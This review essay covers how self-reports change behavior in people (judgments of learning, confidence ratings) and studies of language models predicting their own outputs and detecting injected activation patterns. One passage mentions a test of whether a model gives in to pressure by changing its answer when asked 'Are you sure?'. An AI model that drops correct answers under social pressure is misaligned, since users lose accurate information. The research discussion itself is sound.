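Judging one's own learning while studying can harm memory. Ingendahl (2025), in *On Reactivity to Immediate Judgments of Learning*, tested the main explanations for this harm against pooled data and concluded that none accounts for all of it. Ingendahl traced the harm partly to changes in how people memorize. For example, having to make judgments may change whether a learner pictures two words together or just repeats them. Ingendahl and Undorf (2026), in *Instructed learning strategy use eliminates negative reactivity of immediate judgments of learning*, found that the harm disappeared when they told people which strategies to use.

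Researchers can sometimes keep the self-report and remove its side effect, once they have found how the report causes it. The effect also depends on the material. Ingendahl found no reactivity when people predicted their memory for general knowledge facts, in either short-answer or multiple-choice tests, so students' self-assessment while revising may have little effect on what they remember.

Judging one's own learning can affect later decisions as well as memory. According to *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices* (2026), people who make these judgments choose to restudy more of the material. This makes it harder to use such judgments to find out how people normally manage their studying.

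### Rating one's confidence

Evidence about confidence ratings is more mixed, partly because experimenters ask for them at different times. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, Double and Birney (2024) showed people two squares for 0.16 seconds, one with 45 dots and the other with 55, and asked which had more. In some blocks, people answered "left" or "right". In others, they chose from "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right", so they had to judge their confidence while deciding.

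In the first experiment, with 40 students, accuracy fell from 78% to 75% when people judged their confidence while making a decision, and responses took about a third longer on average. The second experiment, with another 40 students, added a condition in which people decided first and rated their confidence afterwards.

| When people rated their confidence | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never | 79.2% |
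| After deciding | 79.8% |
| While deciding | 71.3% |

Rating confidence afterwards did no detectable harm. A rating can't affect a decision already made, just as the woman's evening diary entry couldn't change whether she had tracked the rain. It can affect only later decisions, for example by leading the person to expect to rate those too. The harm from rating while deciding may be partly due to the four buttons, since choosing among four options may be harder than choosing between two. These two experiments can't separate that effect from the effect of rating itself.

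Other studies do find that confidence ratings affect later decisions. *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression* (2025) compared 94 patients with depression and 97 healthy people. Rating their confidence after each decision slowed both groups, apparently because they waited for more evidence before answering, but it made only the healthy group more accurate. Siedlecka, Litwin and Paulewicz (2025), in *Reporting Confidence Reduces the Benefits of Response Revisions*, found that reporting confidence brought no improvement in simple perceptual and memory tasks. People who reported their confidence also gained less from revising their answers.

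Some of the effect may come from the question's wording. Double and Birney describe an experiment with older adults in which rating confidence during Raven's matrices helped people who already believed they were good at reasoning and hurt people who didn't, even after controlling for their actual ability. In a later experiment, people rated only how confident they were that two squares were the same color, and this irrelevant rating had a similar effect. The effect disappeared when the question left out the word "confident". The word seems to remind people of what they think of themselves, and they then perform accordingly.

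These ratings can also make people worse at judging themselves. In another study in the same review, some people rated their confidence throughout a reasoning test. Compared with people who gave no ratings, they were less accurate afterwards about how well they had done, and their estimates stayed closer to what they had predicted before the test. Rating themselves repeatedly had apparently drawn their attention to their opinion of themselves and away from their performance. Among the findings in people, this comes closest to the thesis that observing oneself limits self-knowledge, though it covers only one kind of rating in one kind of task.

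Ericsson and Simon's account explains much of this. People thinking aloud report thoughts they already have, while giving reasons, predicting one's memory and rating one's confidence can all require new ones. People take longer to decide when they must rate their confidence, which suggests that the rating isn't simply a by-product of deciding. But the account doesn't predict whether a report will help or harm performance. It also risks becoming circular if the only evidence that a question drew attention to something new is a change in performance.

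### Language models that predict their own behavior

Research on self-observation in language models has mostly concerned how accurately they describe themselves. A model can describe itself correctly by repeating descriptions of it from its training text, so a correct self-description doesn't necessarily show that it has access to its own workings. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried to rule this out by testing whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can predict it.

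Researchers first recorded how a model responded to many prompts. They then trained it further (fine-tuning) on about 30,000 questions about those responses. One prompt was "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model had answered "Togo", they trained it to reply "o" when asked what the second character of its response to that prompt would be. They also asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

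Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior. If the examples contained everything needed to predict the first model, the second should predict it as well as the first model could, or better if the second was more capable. They tested both models on kinds of tasks that were not in this training.

| Model to predict | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
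|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so greater general ability can't explain both results. Before training, GPT-4o predicted itself with only 32.6% accuracy, about what it would have scored by always guessing the most common answer. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2%. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

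The models also learned something about how likely their answers were. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. In a test of this kind, fine-tuning reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. The other model's gap was 21.3 points, even after training on Llama's behavior. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they gave no direct information about these probabilities.

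Binder and colleagues also changed the behavior of the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorized facts about how it used to behave, its predictions should have kept matching its old behavior.

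Binder and colleagues define introspection as reporting a fact that a stronger model could not report even with all of the first model's training data. In their experiment, the second model had only examples of the first model's behavior, which they assume are roughly as useful as the full training data. One objection is that the first model's advantage could in principle come from something in its original training that the examples failed to convey. The first model's predictions changed after its behavior changed, which makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it.

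The models failed to predict their own behavior when it was more complicated. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. In one test, a model had to predict whether it would give in to pressure, for example by changing its answer when someone asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage. Learning to predict themselves also did not make the models consistently better at other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

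Binder and colleagues speculate that a model predicts itself by working out its next word internally and then extracting the relevant property of that word. This would explain why a single word is easier to predict than a story, which a model can't compose in the one pass through its network that it makes before replying. This difficulty is narrower than the limits on exact self-simulation, because the model would be running only a small part of its own processing. The models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about what current ones could predict.

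### Asking a model about an inserted state

Later experiments test whether a model can report something researchers have put inside it. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers find the pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and add it to the model's activations while it runs. They then ask the model whether it notices anything unusual, and they can check its answer because they know what they added.

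*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes telling models that someone might inject "thoughts" into them, then asking whether they noticed any, both with and without an injection. The models sometimes noticed the injection and named the concept. When the injected thought was about capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported it immediately, before it had affected the model's writing, so the model could not have inferred it by reading its own output. The model also described the thought as standing out unnaturally, but according to the paper, such details may be embellishments suggested by the prompt.

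A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a model that answers "yes" 40% of the time regardless of what happens will appear to detect 40% of injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore credits a model with awareness only if it reports injections more often than it raises false alarms. It also measures how often a model both reports an injection and names the concept, and, separately, how often it names the concept when the researchers begin its reply for it, so that it no longer has to decide whether there was an injection. Of 500 concepts tested in Gemma3-27B, 242 had a detection rate of at least 32%. Results also depended on the settings, and were best when the pattern was added at layer 37 of the model's 62 layers.

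A model can detect an injection without being able to identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model detected many injections and raised no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials, respectively. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. But after correctly reporting an injection, the models often named the wrong concept, and apples were a common guess. They seem to have registered that something was odd without reliable access to its content, as a person might know that she has forgotten something without knowing what.

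A model may also contain information about its state that it doesn't report. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, inserted concepts while a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters processed an earlier part of a conversation, and later asked whether it had noticed. It normally said no, yet its middle layers contained a clear signal favoring "yes" that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to inserted concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the document did more than make the model readier to say "yes" to everything.

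The document also helped the model identify the concept. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would provide 3.17 bits of information. The model's answers provided 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, about a fifth and a third of the maximum. As with the word "confident" in experiments on people, self-reports depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them, so a single failure to report a state is poor evidence that a model has no access to it.

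### Does asking a model change it?

None of these model experiments measures reactivity. Binder and colleagues check a model's prediction against an answer it gives in a separate conversation, where the prediction doesn't appear, so the prediction can't influence the answer. In the injection tests, researchers question the model both with and without an inserted concept, so the comparison shows whether the model can detect the concept, but not whether the question changes its state.

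A language model's prediction of its own answer could change that answer, because everything the model has written earlier in a conversation is part of the input for what it writes next. Researchers could measure this reactivity by giving a model the same questions with and without first asking it to predict its answers, and comparing the results. They could measure accuracy separately by comparing each prediction with the answer that followed it.

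Africa and Ting's experiment allows roughly this comparison. In one group, the models graded themselves but the grades didn't count towards their reward. In the control group, the models gave no grades. A difference in how well the two groups learned the task would show the effect of self-grading alone. However, this would be an effect on training, and asking a finished model a question might have a different effect.

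Training can also complicate studies of accuracy. A model might get better at predicting itself because training made its behavior simpler, not because it learned more about that behavior. Binder and colleagues checked for this by selecting prompts so that the answers were about equally varied before and after training, and the results held. They also found that Llama behaved slightly differently after learning to predict itself, so they trained the other model on Llama's new behavior. Fine-tuning on almost anything can shift a model's behavior a little, so the change may have had nothing to do with self-prediction.
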